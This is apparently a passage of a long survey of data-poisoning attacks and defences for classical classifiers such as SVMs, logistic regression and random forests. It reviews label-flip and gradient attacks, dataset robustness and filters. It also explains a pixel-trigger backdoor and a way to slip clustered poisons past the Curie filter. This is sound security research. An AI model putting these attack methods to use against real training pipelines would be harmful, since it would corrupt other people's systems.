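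They then trained linear SVMs on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. Each SVM had 100 training images and C = 1, and the attacker had 500 held-out images. In the runs the paper shows, one added image raised the error from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. The first point on each curve gives the error after the label was flipped but before the search changed the image. That error was much lower, so most of the damage came from the search and not from the wrong label.

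Each image came to look more like the digit on its label. A 7 labelled "1" lost the slant of its lower stroke, the lower part of a 9 labelled "8" became rounder, and a faint ring appeared around a 4 labelled "0". The resulting images are blurred, and a careful labeller might well notice them.

These striking figures come from single runs that Biggio and colleagues call exemplary. When they repeated the experiment with several attack images and fresh random samples, the average error grew steadily with the number of attack images, but individual results varied a lot, which they attributed to the small training and held-out sets. One image in 101 is also a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, and the experiment doesn't show what one image would do among 60,000.

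The error on the attacker's held-out images was generally higher than the error on the test images. Biggio and colleagues attribute this to the smaller sample. Muñoz-González and colleagues attribute it to the attacker having optimised the loss on those same images, which seems a better explanation. The attack overfits to the held-out images, much as a learner can overfit to its training data, so an attacker who relies on the held-out error will overestimate the attack's effect on new images.

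The attacker also needs the true training set and the freedom to choose the label, and places several attack points one after another instead of choosing them together. Biggio and colleagues call the procedure crude, so a better search might do more damage with the same number of examples.

### Choosing which labels to flip

Some attackers can't write new examples but can change labels. PDFRate, an online tool that looks for malware in PDF files, lets its users confirm or correct its verdicts, and a hostile user can lie. This attacker chooses which of the n training examples to relabel instead of optimising an example's position. If they can flip, say, 20 labels, they must pick the 20 that do the most harm.

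In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (2012), Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tried to find the best 20 labels to flip out of 300 by brute force. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations, and each requires a training run. They gave up after a month on a 12-core workstation. An attacker can't simply rank the examples by their effect on the current classifier either, because each flip changes the classifier and therefore the effect of the next flip.

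Their method, ALFA, replaces the problem with an easier one. It looks for label flips that make the original classifier fit the contaminated labels badly and a new one fit them well. If training then finds the new classifier, that classifier should fit the original labels badly. ALFA minimises the new classifier's loss on the contaminated labels, plus its penalty, minus the original classifier's loss on the same labels.

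For example, a message might have a y·f(x) of 2 under the original classifier and −1 under the new one, where y is the correct label. If the attacker leaves the label alone, the message's hinge loss is 0 under the original classifier and 2 under the new one, which adds 2 to the total. If the attacker flips the label, the losses are 3 and 0, which subtracts 3. Flipping is better by 5, so this message is a strong candidate.

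ALFA alternates between two standard calculations: choosing which labels to flip while the classifier is fixed, and training the SVM while the flips are fixed. It allows fractions of a flip so that the first calculation becomes a linear programme. In the first round it has no new classifier yet, so it picks the messages that the original classifier gets right by the widest margin. Later rounds replace some of them with messages that do more damage together. ALFA usually settled within 5 to 10 rounds, which took about 3 seconds for 300 examples.

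Xiao, Xiao and Eckert compared ALFA with three simple strategies on ten public datasets: flipping labels at random, flipping the labels of the examples nearest the boundary, and flipping the labels of those furthest from it. They measured the share of labels an attacker must flip before the error reaches 50 per cent, which on balanced test data is no better than guessing. The table gives results for four of the datasets, with 200 training examples each.

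| Dataset | Linear, random | Linear, furthest first | Linear, ALFA | RBF, random | RBF, furthest first | RBF, ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dna | 42.5% | 45.8% | 44.2% | 40.9% | 31.6% | 17.0% |
| letter | 40.2% | 17.1% | 18.6% | 31.0% | 14.1% | 10.9% |
| satimage | 45.4% | 29.8% | 25.5% | 41.8% | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| covtype | 37.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.2% |

With the RBF kernel, ALFA needed the fewest flips on all ten datasets. The paper claims the same for the linear kernel, but in its table for 200 training examples, flipping the examples furthest from the boundary first took fewer flips on four of the ten. A linear boundary is inflexible, so this cruder strategy may already do most of the harm an attacker can do to it. Flipping the labels nearest the boundary was nearly always the worst strategy, usually worse than flipping at random, because the SVM already tolerates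 mistakes there.

The very low figures for RBF SVMs call for some caution. On covtype, randomly flipping 6.6 per cent of the labels was enough to reach 50 per cent error, so the classifier cannot have been very accurate before the attack. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert used the same penalty setting for every SVM rather than tuning it to each dataset. The share of labels that ALFA had to flip against RBF SVMs also rose with the size of the training set, on one dataset from 4.3 to 9.6 per cent as the set grew from 100 to 300 examples. For linear SVMs, the share stayed roughly constant.

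A larger team that included the same three researchers tuned the settings. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, which first appeared in a journal in 2015, revised ALFA and compared it with three other methods:

- Continuous relaxation treats labels as numbers that can take any value in a range. It follows the slope of the loss with the same kind of equations as the 2012 attack, and every so often turns the labels that have moved furthest into real flips.
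- Tilting looks for flips that turn the boundary through the largest angle. It draws many random sets of flips, favouring reserve points, and keeps the best set.
- Correlated clusters starts from single random flips, tries random additions by retraining, and builds on the ones that raise the error most. It takes far more computing time than the others.

On an artificial dataset with a curved boundary and 200 training examples, correlated clusters raised the error of an RBF classifier from 2.5 to 21.75 per cent by flipping 20 labels. Xiao and colleagues then used 500 examples from each of five public datasets and chose C and γ by cross-validation. With 20 per cent of the labels flipped, the four optimised methods raised the error to nearly 50 per cent on most datasets, while the simple strategies hardly reached 30 per cent. No single method was the most damaging on every dataset, and ALFA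 and tilting sometimes matched correlated clusters with a fraction of the computation. With tuned settings, the optimised attacks were about equally damaging to linear and RBF classifiers, which suggests that the large gap between them in 2012 was partly due to the settings.

The RBF results are consistent with the finding that a bounded kernel limits each example's influence, although Xiao and colleagues think the results partly contradict it. A bounded kernel stops an attacker from gaining influence with extreme features, but an attacker who only flips labels has no extreme features to use. Local influence is also enough to shift a boundary that bends easily.

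Both papers assume that the attacker knows the whole training set and that every label flip counts equally towards the attacker's limit. The second assumption probably makes the attack look more effective than it would be in practice. Optimised flips tend to fall on examples that the original classifier labels correctly by a wide margin, and a human checker would presumably find those mistakes easiest to spot.

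### More general methods

The 2012 attack on SVMs is a special case of machine teaching, which Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, defines as the task of finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and target model. If a teacher knows that a learner puts its boundary midway between the closest examples of the two classes, the teacher can set the boundary at four sales words with only two messages, one with three sales words and one with five. A poisoner is a teacher with bad intentions who can't remove the clean data and so usually needs more examples. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, show that the optimality conditions of training turn the two-level problem into one that gradient methods can handle, and demonstrate this on SVMs, logistic regression and linear regression. The framework also has a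 term for the teacher's effort, so an attacker can count some changes as more effort than others, which the flip experiments did not do. According to *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018), the inputs to such an attack are the original training set, the learning algorithm and the property the attacker wants the trained model to have. An attacker with a substitute dataset can run the same calculation, but the result is optimal only for the substitute.

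For a model with p parameters, the standard calculation based on optimality conditions takes time proportional to p³ and memory proportional to p², and it is accurate only if training has run almost to the exact minimum. For a network with 450,000 parameters, p² is about 200 billion. Muñoz-González and colleagues avoid this calculation with back-gradient optimisation, which replaces the exact minimum with a fixed number of training steps, such as 100. The attack runs these steps forwards and then retraces them backwards, adding up how the poisoned example affected each step. It recalculates the earlier weights on the way back, so it doesn't have to store them. Up to 60 poisoned images almost doubled the error of a logistic regression classifier trained on 1,000 images of all ten digits. In a targeted version, 40 poisoned images raised the error on the digit 8 from about 20 to 50 per cent,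 mostly because the classifier mistook it for a 3, and errors on the other digits changed little. Ten poisoned images hardly affected a convolutional neural network trained on 1,000 images.

A third approach is to choose a target model that makes the errors the attacker wants, then find examples that lead training to produce it. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) give an algorithm that trains a model on the data so far, finds the possible example on which this model's loss exceeds the target's loss by the most, adds that example to the training set, and repeats. If the target classifies a certain kind of spam as legitimate and the current model still confidently blocks it, the next poisoned example might be a message of that kind labelled "legitimate".

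For convex losses with suitable regularisation, Suya and colleagues prove that the trained model approaches any target that training could produce at all. After T poisoned examples, its loss on any possible example exceeds the target's loss by at most

(r(T) + extra loss of the target on the clean data) / (γT).

Here γ is a constant that depends on the task and the target, and it is unrelated to the kernel parameter of the same name. Under their conditions, r(T) grows only logarithmically with T. Suppose the target's total loss on the clean data is 90 higher than the clean model's, γ is 1, and r(T) is small enough to ignore. Then 180 poisoned examples bring the poisoned model's loss to within 0.5 of the target's on every input, and 900 bring it to within 0.1. The worse a target fits the clean data, the more poisoned examples it takes to reach, so a very inaccurate target may be a poor choice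 for an attacker who can add only a few. Suya and colleagues use an existing rule of thumb to pick the target.

In the paper's experiments, the attack came closer to the target than a model-targeted method from 2018 did with the same number of poisoned examples. It was also better at causing errors on one chosen part of the population, and about as good at raising the overall error. The attacker doesn't need to know in advance how many examples they will manage to insert, so the attack suits someone who sends poisoned mail week after week. However, the attacker must know the full training set and be able to add examples with any features and any label.

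Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Hammer and the Nut* that, under certain conditions, an attacker can poison a linear classifier without solving the computationally demanding two-level problem. This is plausible because the 2012 search with the linear kernel ended in a corner of the box, so an attacker who guessed as much could have tried the corners first. However, a box with two features has only four corners, while one with 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴, which is too many to try. The furthest permitted position also isn't always the most damaging. In the example with links, adding a third link weakened the attack. If simple rules work nearly as well, poisoning a linear classifier takes much less skill than solving the two-level problem. Such rules might also depend less on the exact training set, but only a test with a substitute dataset could establish that.

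### An attacker without the training data

Few attackers can see the training set, so the practical threat depends largely on whether an attack computed on similar data would still work. Muñoz-González and colleagues distinguish two forms of limited knowledge. In the first, the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the features but has only substitute data from a similar source. In the second, the attacker has the real training data, perhaps because it is public, but doesn't know which algorithm the victim uses, and so computes the attack on a substitute model.

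Their experiments test only the substitute model. They used 4,601 e-mails, with 54 features that record which words occur, and about 1,100 programs, half of them ransomware. From each set they drew 100 training examples and added up to 20 poisoned ones. The three classifiers were logistic regression, another linear classifier called Adaline, and a small neural network with ten hidden units. When the attacker knew the classifier, a poisoning rate of 15 per cent raised the error on e-mail to as much as 30 per cent for the linear classifiers and 25 per cent for the network.

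Examples that the attacker computed against one linear classifier harmed the other almost as much. They also harmed the network, but less. Examples computed against the network did much less damage to the linear classifiers. With handwritten digits and a larger network, examples computed against logistic regression had no effect on the network, and those computed against the network harmed logistic regression no more than random flips did.

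An attacker who correctly guesses that the victim uses a linear method therefore loses little by not knowing which one. But this attacker still had the victim's exact training set. Biggio and colleagues didn't test their attack with a substitute training set, and Xiao and colleagues leave attackers with limited knowledge to future work.

Substitute data probably works fairly well against linear classifiers. Suppose the attacker in the links example has only a substitute inbox, in which every clean message, including the held-out one, contains one more sales word. The filter trained on this inbox has its boundary at five sales words instead of four. The search still ends at two links, because the useful direction depends on a pattern that both inboxes share. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes is stronger evidence, since it did great damage using a public word list and none of the victim's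 mail. Substitute data should weaken an attack more if the attack depends on fine details of the training set, such as which examples happen to be margin support vectors. With 100 training images, those details differ a lot from one sample to the next, so the jump to between 15 and 20 per cent error from one added image is probably a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve with substitute data.

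## How much damage do these attacks do, and are some datasets safe?

The 2012 attack did striking damage with one added image, but only in single runs on very small training sets. In later tests on larger datasets, the damage ranged from almost none to enough to make a spam filter useless. It depended far more on the dataset than on the choice of attack.

### The same attacks on seven datasets

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, compared four of the strongest indiscriminate attacks, including the model-targeted attack from the previous section, on undefended linear SVMs and logistic regression. The attacker knew the training data and the learning algorithm, and could add any example from the feasible set with any label. The attacker added 3 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, so 2.9 per cent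 of the resulting training set was poisoned. The table shows the error before the attack and after the most damaging of the four.

| Dataset | Task | SVM before | SVM after | Logistic regression before | Logistic regression after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6–9 | handwritten 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 3.0% | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| MNIST 1–7 | handwritten 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 3.6% | 2.2% | 4.0% |
| Adult | high or low income, from census data | 21.5% | 24.7% | 20.1% | 22.6% |
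| Dogfish | photograph of a dog or a fish | 0.8% | 8.7% | 1.7% | 8.5% |
| MNIST 4–9 | handwritten 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 10.9% | 5.1% | 10.9% |
| Filtered Enron | spam or legitimate mail | 0.2% | 33.3% | 0.3% | 33.3% |
| Enron | spam or legitimate mail | 2.9% | 34.8% | 2.5% | 35.6% |

The four attacks mostly did similar damage on any one dataset. Suya and colleagues call an attack effective if it raises the error by more than the poisoning rate, and they class the first three datasets as robust. This classification depends on measuring the increase in percentage points. The SVM's error on 6 and 9 rose tenfold, and Suya and colleagues concede that the ratio might matter more in a security application.

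A classifier's error before the attack is a poor guide to the damage. Filtered Enron is the Enron mail without the 3 per cent of messages nearest the boundary, which makes it the easiest dataset in the table for an SVM trained on clean data and one of the two worst under attack. Adult is the hardest to classify, but poisoning adds little to its error.

The Dogfish figures probably make the classifier look more robust than it is. The attacker had access to the test images, and the attack badly overfitted to them, so the team also took errors on the training images into account. The error reached 31.8 per cent on the test images alone, compared with 6.5 per cent on the training images. One poisoned example per 1,000 clean ones raised the test error from 0.8 to 9.5 per cent.

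### Separation, spread and the reach of the attacker

To explain these differences, Suya and colleagues worked out the best possible attack in a simple case with one feature, where each class is normally distributed around its own mean with the same standard deviation σ. Inputs must lie between −u and u. The classifier's weight can only be +1 or −1, so training chooses a direction and an offset by minimising the hinge loss.

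They prove that the attacker needs at most two kinds of example here, negatives at u and positives at −u. If u is large enough, the best attack reverses the weight and makes most predictions wrong. Otherwise, it can only shift the boundary.

Suppose that the class means are −2 and 2, σ is 1, and there are again 3 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones. The clean boundary is at 0 and the error is 2.3 per cent. To reverse the weight, the attacker puts half of the poisoned examples at each end. With a weight of +1, the clean examples have an average hinge loss of 0.08 and each poisoned example has a loss of 1 + u. With a weight of −1, the clean examples have an average loss of 3.00 and the poisoned ones have none. Training therefore prefers the reversed weight once

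0.03 × (1 + u) ≥ 3.00 − 0.08, which means that u is at least about 96.

The error is then 97.7 per cent. If the system rejects inputs beyond 20, say, the attacker cannot do this, and the best remaining plan is to put all the poisoned examples at one end. The boundary moves by a distance s, until the clean examples that resist the move balance the poisoned ones:

½Φ(s − 1) − ½Φ(−s − 1) = 0.03.

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, so the two terms count the clean examples of each class with a positive hinge loss. The solution is s = 0.124, which gives a new error of ½Φ(−2 + s) + ½Φ(−2 − s), or 2.36 per cent. The attack has raised the error by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

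The same calculation for other classes shows what each factor does.

| Class means | σ | Clean error | Error after the best shift | Smallest u that allows reversal | Error after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and 2 | 1 | 2.28% | 2.36% | about 96 | 97.7% |
| −1 and 1 | 1 | 15.87% | 15.93% | about 53 | 84.1% |
| −2 and 2 | 2 | 15.87% | 15.95% | about 88 | 84.1% |
| −2 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.003% | 0.012% | about 99 | almost 100% |

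Moving the classes closer together nearly halves the reach the attacker needs. The spread has little effect on that threshold, but it largely determines the error when the attacker's reach is below it.

The jump from almost no damage to almost total failure comes from restricting the weight to two values. A real SVM can shrink its weight gradually, and does when extreme poisoned examples would otherwise add too much loss. The scores of the clean examples then bunch around zero, where a small change in the offset changes many predictions. In simulations with unrestricted weights, the error rose smoothly with u, and faster when the classes overlapped more.

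Suya and colleagues measured the same quantities for real datasets along the clean classifier's weight vector. In MNIST 6–9, the class means are 6.9 standard deviations apart, and this gap covers 24 per cent of the range that the feasible set allows. In Enron, the gap is 1.2 standard deviations and covers only 1 per cent of the range, so an attacker can place examples a hundred times further apart than the class means.

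Adult fits this explanation less well. Its classes are 9.65 standard deviations apart when measured only on the test examples that the clean SVM classifies correctly, but 1.45 when measured on all of them. The team leaves out the misclassified examples because an attack can't add an error where there already was one. That is reasonable, but the choice determines whether Adult looks like the safest dataset or one of the most exposed.

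Two tests provide some evidence that these factors cause the vulnerability. When the team let the poisoned images in MNIST 1–7 have pixel values up to 10 instead of 1, the attack raised the SVM's error by 15.6 percentage points instead of 2.4. Such images couldn't exist, but the clean data and the clean classifier were unchanged. In the second test, the team replaced images far from the boundary with copies of images near it, and the damage rose from 2.4 to as much as 8.1 points. That change also affected how much of the feasible range the gap covered, so the test doesn't isolate one factor.

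### What a robust dataset is robust against

The best known attack may be far from the best possible one. Suya and colleagues show this with an upper bound. For any linear classifier h, leaving out the penalty on the weights,

error after poisoning ≤ average loss of h on clean data + 0.03 × largest loss of h on any permitted example.

The hinge loss is at least 1 for every mistake, so the poisoned classifier's error cannot exceed its average hinge loss. Training picks the classifier with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data together, so its total cannot exceed that of h. A defender can therefore search for the h that minimizes the right-hand side.

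For MNIST 1–7, Suya and colleagues' upper bound on the error is 20.1 per cent, while the best attack reached 3.6 per cent. For Dogfish, the figures are 34.9 and 8.7 per cent. They suspect that the true worst case is well below the bound, because the bound covers only errors on the training data and the hinge loss overstates the number of mistakes. But nobody has ruled out an attack that pushes the error on MNIST 1–7 to 10 per cent.

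On Enron, several of the attacks did less damage with more poisoned examples. The best possible attack would never do this, because an attacker can always choose the extra examples so that they don't weaken the attack. Better attacks therefore exist, at least for that dataset.

A result for one pair of digits also does not carry over to handwritten digits in general. At the same poisoning rate, attacks by other teams on classifiers for all ten digits raised the error from 7.4 to 15.4 per cent for an SVM and from 7.7 to 30.6 per cent for logistic regression. With ten classes, the attacker can concentrate on the pair easiest to confuse. Resistance to an attack depends on the combination of data, learner, feasible set and poisoning rate, so a change to any one of them requires a new test.

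### The fewest flips that could change one prediction

An attacker may want to change the prediction for one input, such as their own loan application, rather than raise the classifier's average error. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) measures this risk for each input separately. The attacker can flip training labels but cannot change features, and knows only that the victim uses a linear classifier. For a given input, the robustness r of a training set is the smallest number of label flips needed for some linear classifier to fit every label in the poisoned set and assign that input the label the attacker wants.

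The number r is easier to work with when described as the smallest number of mistakes that a linear classifier can make on the original training labels while giving the attacker's answer. The two descriptions are equivalent because any linear classifier that gives this answer fits all the training labels once the attacker flips exactly those it gets wrong.

Gupta and colleagues prove that deciding whether r is below a given number is NP-complete. Their proof starts from the vertex cover problem, which asks for the smallest set of points in a network that touches every line. In a triangle, for example, two points are enough. The proof turns the network into a training set with one feature per point and one extra feature:

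- Each point becomes a negative example that has only that point's feature.
- Each line becomes a positive example that has the features of its two endpoints and the extra feature.
- The target input has only the extra feature, and the attacker wants it to be negative.

For classifiers without an offset, the attacker's answer requires a negative weight on the extra feature. A line's example can then stay positive only if at least one of its endpoints has a positive weight, which contradicts that endpoint's negative label unless the attacker flips it. The flipped points must therefore touch every line. Flipping a line's label instead is never better than flipping one of its endpoints. A fast way to compute r would thus also solve vertex cover quickly, which computer scientists think is impossible in general.

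The printed proof does not account for the offset. A classifier with every weight equal to 0.9 and an offset of −1 fits all the original labels and already gives the attacker's answer, so r is zero for every network. This is easy to fix by adding enough blank examples with positive labels, which rule out a negative offset.

Since r is usually too hard to compute exactly, Gupta and colleagues bound it from above and below. For the lower bound, they split the training set into parts small enough to solve exactly, find the fewest mistakes a classifier can make on each, and add these up. A classifier for the whole set must make at least the minimum number of mistakes on each part, so the sum can't exceed r. But a linear classifier with hundreds of features can usually fit a small part perfectly, whatever answer it has to give on the target, and the lower bound is zero when this happens for every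 part.

For the upper bound, they add copies of the target with the attacker's label to the training set and train a classifier on the result. The number of copies is one more than the number of original training examples. If the classifier gives the target the attacker's label, the number of original labels it gets wrong is an upper bound on r. They train ten such classifiers and keep the lowest count.

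They computed both bounds for every test input in 15 datasets. They then flipped the labels that gave the upper bound, trained a new classifier without the added copies, and checked whether it gave the answer the attacker wanted. The table gives averages for seven of the datasets.

| Dataset | Training examples | Lower bound | Upper bound | Upper bound as share of training set | Attacker's answer after retraining |
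|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 0 or 4 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 | 0.8% | 17% |
| Letter D or O | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38.2 | 2.9% | 55% |
| Essay scores (BERT features) | 11,678 | 0.00 | 351 | 3.0% | 22% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 3.2% | 33% |
| Pullover or shirt | 10,800 | 0.01 | 1,390 | 12.9% | 98% |
| Tweets (word counts) | 18,000 | 7.7 | 4,256 | 23.6% | 100% |
| Loan applications | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 | 31.7% | 93% |

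In their introduction, Gupta and colleagues give 3 per cent as the lowest average, but the average for the handwritten digits is below 1 per cent. For one test image of a handwritten 0, their program found two training images of 0s that, when relabelled as 4s, cause a linear classifier to classify the test image as a 4. For some other test images, relabelling one training image was enough.

### Existence is not the same as training

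A low r means that a suitable classifier exists, but the victim's training may not find it. Many linear classifiers may fit the digit data with two labels changed, and only some of them classify the test image as a 4. SVM training favours small weights, and may produce a classifier that disagrees with two of the 1,404 labels.

After retraining, the flips worked for only 17 per cent of the test inputs on the handwritten digits. Across all 15 datasets, they worked at least 93 per cent of the time where the average upper bound was above 12 per cent of the training set, and between 17 and 55 per cent where it was about 4 per cent or less. The attacks that seem to need very few flips are therefore mostly the ones that often fail under ordinary training. These figures only partly support Gupta and colleagues' claim that their bound is an effective measure of poisoning.

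The measure can also make an input look safer than it is. Suppose that the best linear classifier for 1,000 messages gets 200 of them wrong. Then r is at least 200 for every input, even one that the filter already classifies as the attacker wants, because the definition requires a perfect fit to the poisoned labels. A real attacker doesn't need a perfect fit, so a high r on a noisy dataset may reflect the noise more than the input's safety. The researchers also ran an older method, IP-Relabel, which uses knowledge of the victim's loss function. On a set of 6,920 film-review sentences, it proposed 67 flips on average, against an upper bound of 1,758, and its flips produced the attacker's answer 61 per cent of the time.

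### Random flips on two image collections

A simpler experiment measures how random wrong labels affect average error. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained three classifiers on 8,000 images from MNIST and 8,000 from Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of small pictures of clothes with ten classes. The classifiers were logistic regression, a linear SVM and a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees. They chose the images to corrupt uniformly at random and gave each one a random wrong label. The table shows the error on 2,000 clean test images.

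| Data and classifier | No flips | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 10.0% | 12.4% | 14.1% | 17.0% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 16.0% | 18.8% | 19.6% | 21.0% |
| MNIST, random forest | 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 17.1% | 19.0% | 20.3% | 22.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 23.4% | 28.5% | 30.0% | 29.4% |
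| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 15.5% | 16.2% | 16.1% | 15.7% |

The attacks clearly did more damage to the linear classifiers than to the random forest. Small differences in the table mean little, because the experiment used a single random seed and chance can shift an error rate near 30 per cent by about one percentage point on 2,000 images. Chance probably explains why the SVM on Fashion-MNIST did slightly better with 20 per cent of the labels flipped than with 10 per cent.

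These figures understate the damage an attacker could do with the same number of flips. When 20 per cent of the labels are flipped, about 80 per cent of the images of each digit keep the correct label, and each of the nine wrong labels gets only about 2 per cent. An attacker who wants 4s to pass for 9s would flip only the labels of 4s, and could mislabel most of them by changing little more than 5 per cent of all labels. Xiao and colleagues optimised which labels to flip, and at a rate of 20 per cent their attacks left two-class SVMs barely better than guessing on most datasets.

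For the same reason, the random forest's good result applies only to random noise. Khan and Abusaqer say that it doesn't show general robustness, and their second experiment supports this. They put a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in the corner of some training images and labelled these images as class 0. At a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, the random forest assigned class 0 to every MNIST test image from another class that carried the square. Its accuracy on ordinary images was practically unchanged.

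### Low average damage, high individual risk

Khan and Abusaqer's backdoor worked just as well on the linear classifiers. At a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, logistic regression on MNIST was 90.1 per cent accurate on clean images, the same as before the attack, but it classified 98.6 per cent of the images with a white square in the corner as class 0. The corner of an MNIST image is nearly always black, so clean images barely constrain the weights of those pixels. The attacker can set these weights almost freely without affecting predictions on clean images.

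Targeted attacks without a trigger barely change the average error for a different reason, which is that each one changes only a few answers. Suppose a provider tests a filter on 1,000 messages, and for each message, flipping a particular group of ten training labels would change the filter's answer on it and on three similar messages. Any one attack then raises the test error by at most 0.4 percentage points, though every message is at risk from some attack. To change all 1,000 answers at once, the attacker would have to combine about 250 groups, or 2,500 flips. Some of these flips would conflict, because one target might need a training message labelled as spam and another might need the same message labelled as legitimate.

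An indiscriminate attack has to use one set of poisoned examples against all test inputs, whereas a targeted attacker can choose a new set for each victim. Suya and colleagues therefore warn against adding up single-input risks to estimate average damage. It is just as serious a mistake to treat a small rise in average error as proof that no individual is exposed.

A practitioner who wants to rely on a dataset needs more than one measurement. The quickest, proposed by Suya and colleagues, is the gap between the classes relative to their spread and to the feasible range. It takes seconds on a laptop and shows whether tighter limits on inputs might help. The practitioner should then run several optimised attacks at the poisoning rate the threat model allows and measure the error on examples not used to design them, since the Dogfish attack did far more damage on the images used to design it.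 They should also break down errors by class and by any group that matters, because an average can hide a doubling of the error on one kind of customer. Random label flips are useful only as a baseline for honest mistakes.

High-stakes individual decisions need a separate check. For an SVM without an offset, the stability bound shows which scores are too far from zero to change sign when a given number of examples are replaced. For the remaining inputs, the practitioner can compute a small set of harmful label flips, retrain the actual model with those flips in the training data, and count how often the answer changes. If the attacker might also control test inputs, the practitioner also has to look for triggers, most obviously in features that are almost constant in the clean data.

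## How do filters and noise corrections fare against an attacker who knows them?

A provider who can't keep hostile messages out of the training set can try to delete them before training, or train in a way that gives wrong labels less influence. Both methods often do very well in experiments where the attacker ignores them, but an attacker who adapts to them is much harder to defend against.

### What common filters assume

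The simplest filter computes the mean of each class and deletes the examples furthest from it, say the furthest 5 per cent. This works only if a poisoned example has to be extreme to do harm. If the clean data lie at −1 and +1 and the attacker adds one example at 101, the filter deletes it. But it keeps examples that the attacker places just inside the limit.

Nearest-neighbour relabelling checks the labels instead. For each training example, it finds the, say, ten most similar ones and changes the example's label if at least six of them have the other label. When random noise has flipped 10 per cent of all labels, six or more of the ten neighbours have wrong labels only about once in 7,000 cases, so the method repairs nearly all the damage. It fails when an attacker concentrates the flips on similar examples. If an attacker flips the labels of 80 out of 100 near-identical messages, most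 neighbours of the 20 correctly labelled ones have false labels, so the filter flips nearly all of those 20 as well.

In "Reject on negative impact", the early spam defence that caught the dictionary attack, the provider trains the filter with and without each message and discards the message if including it noticeably lowers accuracy on held-out mail. This requires mail known to be clean and an extra training run for every message. It also misses targeted attacks, because blocking one rival's bid hardly changes the average accuracy.

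Testing messages one at a time can also miss harm that they cause only in combination. In the earlier example of a linear SVM with 100 clean examples, 33 poisoned examples at position 3 leave the weight unchanged, and the 34th reverses every prediction. A provider who tests each of the 34 against the clean data alone finds no harm in any and accepts them all. Testing each one against everything accepted so far would catch the 34th, but an attack whose damage builds up gradually could stay below the threshold at every step.

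Laishram and Phoha (2016), in *Curie*, designed a filter for the 2012 attack on SVMs. They assume that a poisoned example looks like ordinary data except for its label. Their filter works in four steps:

1. Group the training examples into clusters by their features, ignoring the labels.
2. Add the label to each example as an extra feature, multiplied by a large weight ω.
3. Calculate each example's average squared distance to other examples in its cluster.
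4. Delete every example whose average distance is more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean.

A handwritten 0 labelled "1" falls into a cluster of other 0s but differs from them in the extra feature, so its average distance is large.

Laishram and Phoha tested the Curie filter with a linear SVM on 2,500 images of the digits 0 and 1. Adding 125 poisoned images, a rate of 4.8 per cent, lowered accuracy from 99.2 to 85.1 per cent without the filter and to 99.0 per cent with it. The difference between the filtered and unfiltered results may be partly an artefact, because they measured accuracy by cross-validation and don't say that they removed the poisoned images from the test folds.

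They also describe Curie as not very sensitive to ω. With 50 poisoned images, accuracy was at least 99 per cent for the values they tried from 100 to 5,000, but it fell to 94.8 per cent at ω = 1 and 91.7 per cent at ω = 10,000. Both are worse than the 95.7 per cent they got with no filter.

More importantly, the attack in these tests was not designed to evade the filter. Laishram and Phoha point out that to beat Curie, an attacker would have to evade it and poison the SVM with the same examples, and they knew of no attack that did both. Their distance formula suggests that an attacker could do so by placing many identical examples, all with the same label, away from the genuine data. These examples would form their own cluster, where the average distance between them is zero. Curie deletes only examples with large distances, so it would keep them all.

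### A correction that expects random flips

A provider can also keep all the examples and change how the classifier is trained. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov proposed this for SVMs in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011). Their method corrects the matrix of signed similarities between examples, Q_ij = yᵢyⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The correction treats each label as if it might have flipped independently with probability μ. The product yᵢyⱼ keeps its sign if both labels flip or neither does, and changes sign if exactly one does. Averaged over all possible flips, the product shrinks by the factor

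(1 − μ)² + μ² − 2μ(1 − μ) = (1 − 2μ)².

The diagonal entries stay the same because yᵢ² is always 1. The correction multiplies every off-diagonal entry by (1 − 2μ)², which is 0.64 for μ = 0.1 and 0.16 for μ = 0.3.

In an ordinary SVM, a mislabelled message often has the maximum multiplier C, while the honest messages around it are reserve points with a multiplier of zero. Shrinking the off-diagonal entries makes examples support each other less, so more of the honest ones get a positive multiplier and regain some influence. At μ = 0.5 the off-diagonal entries are zero. With an RBF kernel and equally large classes, every example then has the same multiplier, and the SVM compares a message's average similarity to each class, much as it does under very heavy regularisation.

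This could help against some chosen flips too. Optimised flips tend to fall on messages that the original classifier gets right by a wide margin, and their unflipped neighbours are the reserve points that the correction brings back. But the correction assumes that one μ holds for the whole dataset and that flips are independent, and an attacker can violate both assumptions.

For example, suppose an RBF SVM without an offset is trained on data that includes ten identical messages unlike any others in the set. If the attacker flips six of their ten labels, the corrected SVM gives these messages the false label whatever value of μ the provider chooses. The four correct labels can't outweigh the six false ones because the correction treats all ten alike. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* describes its investigation as preliminary, and its main finding is that an attacker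 who controls some of the training data can subvert an SVM.

### The most damage an attack can do past a filter

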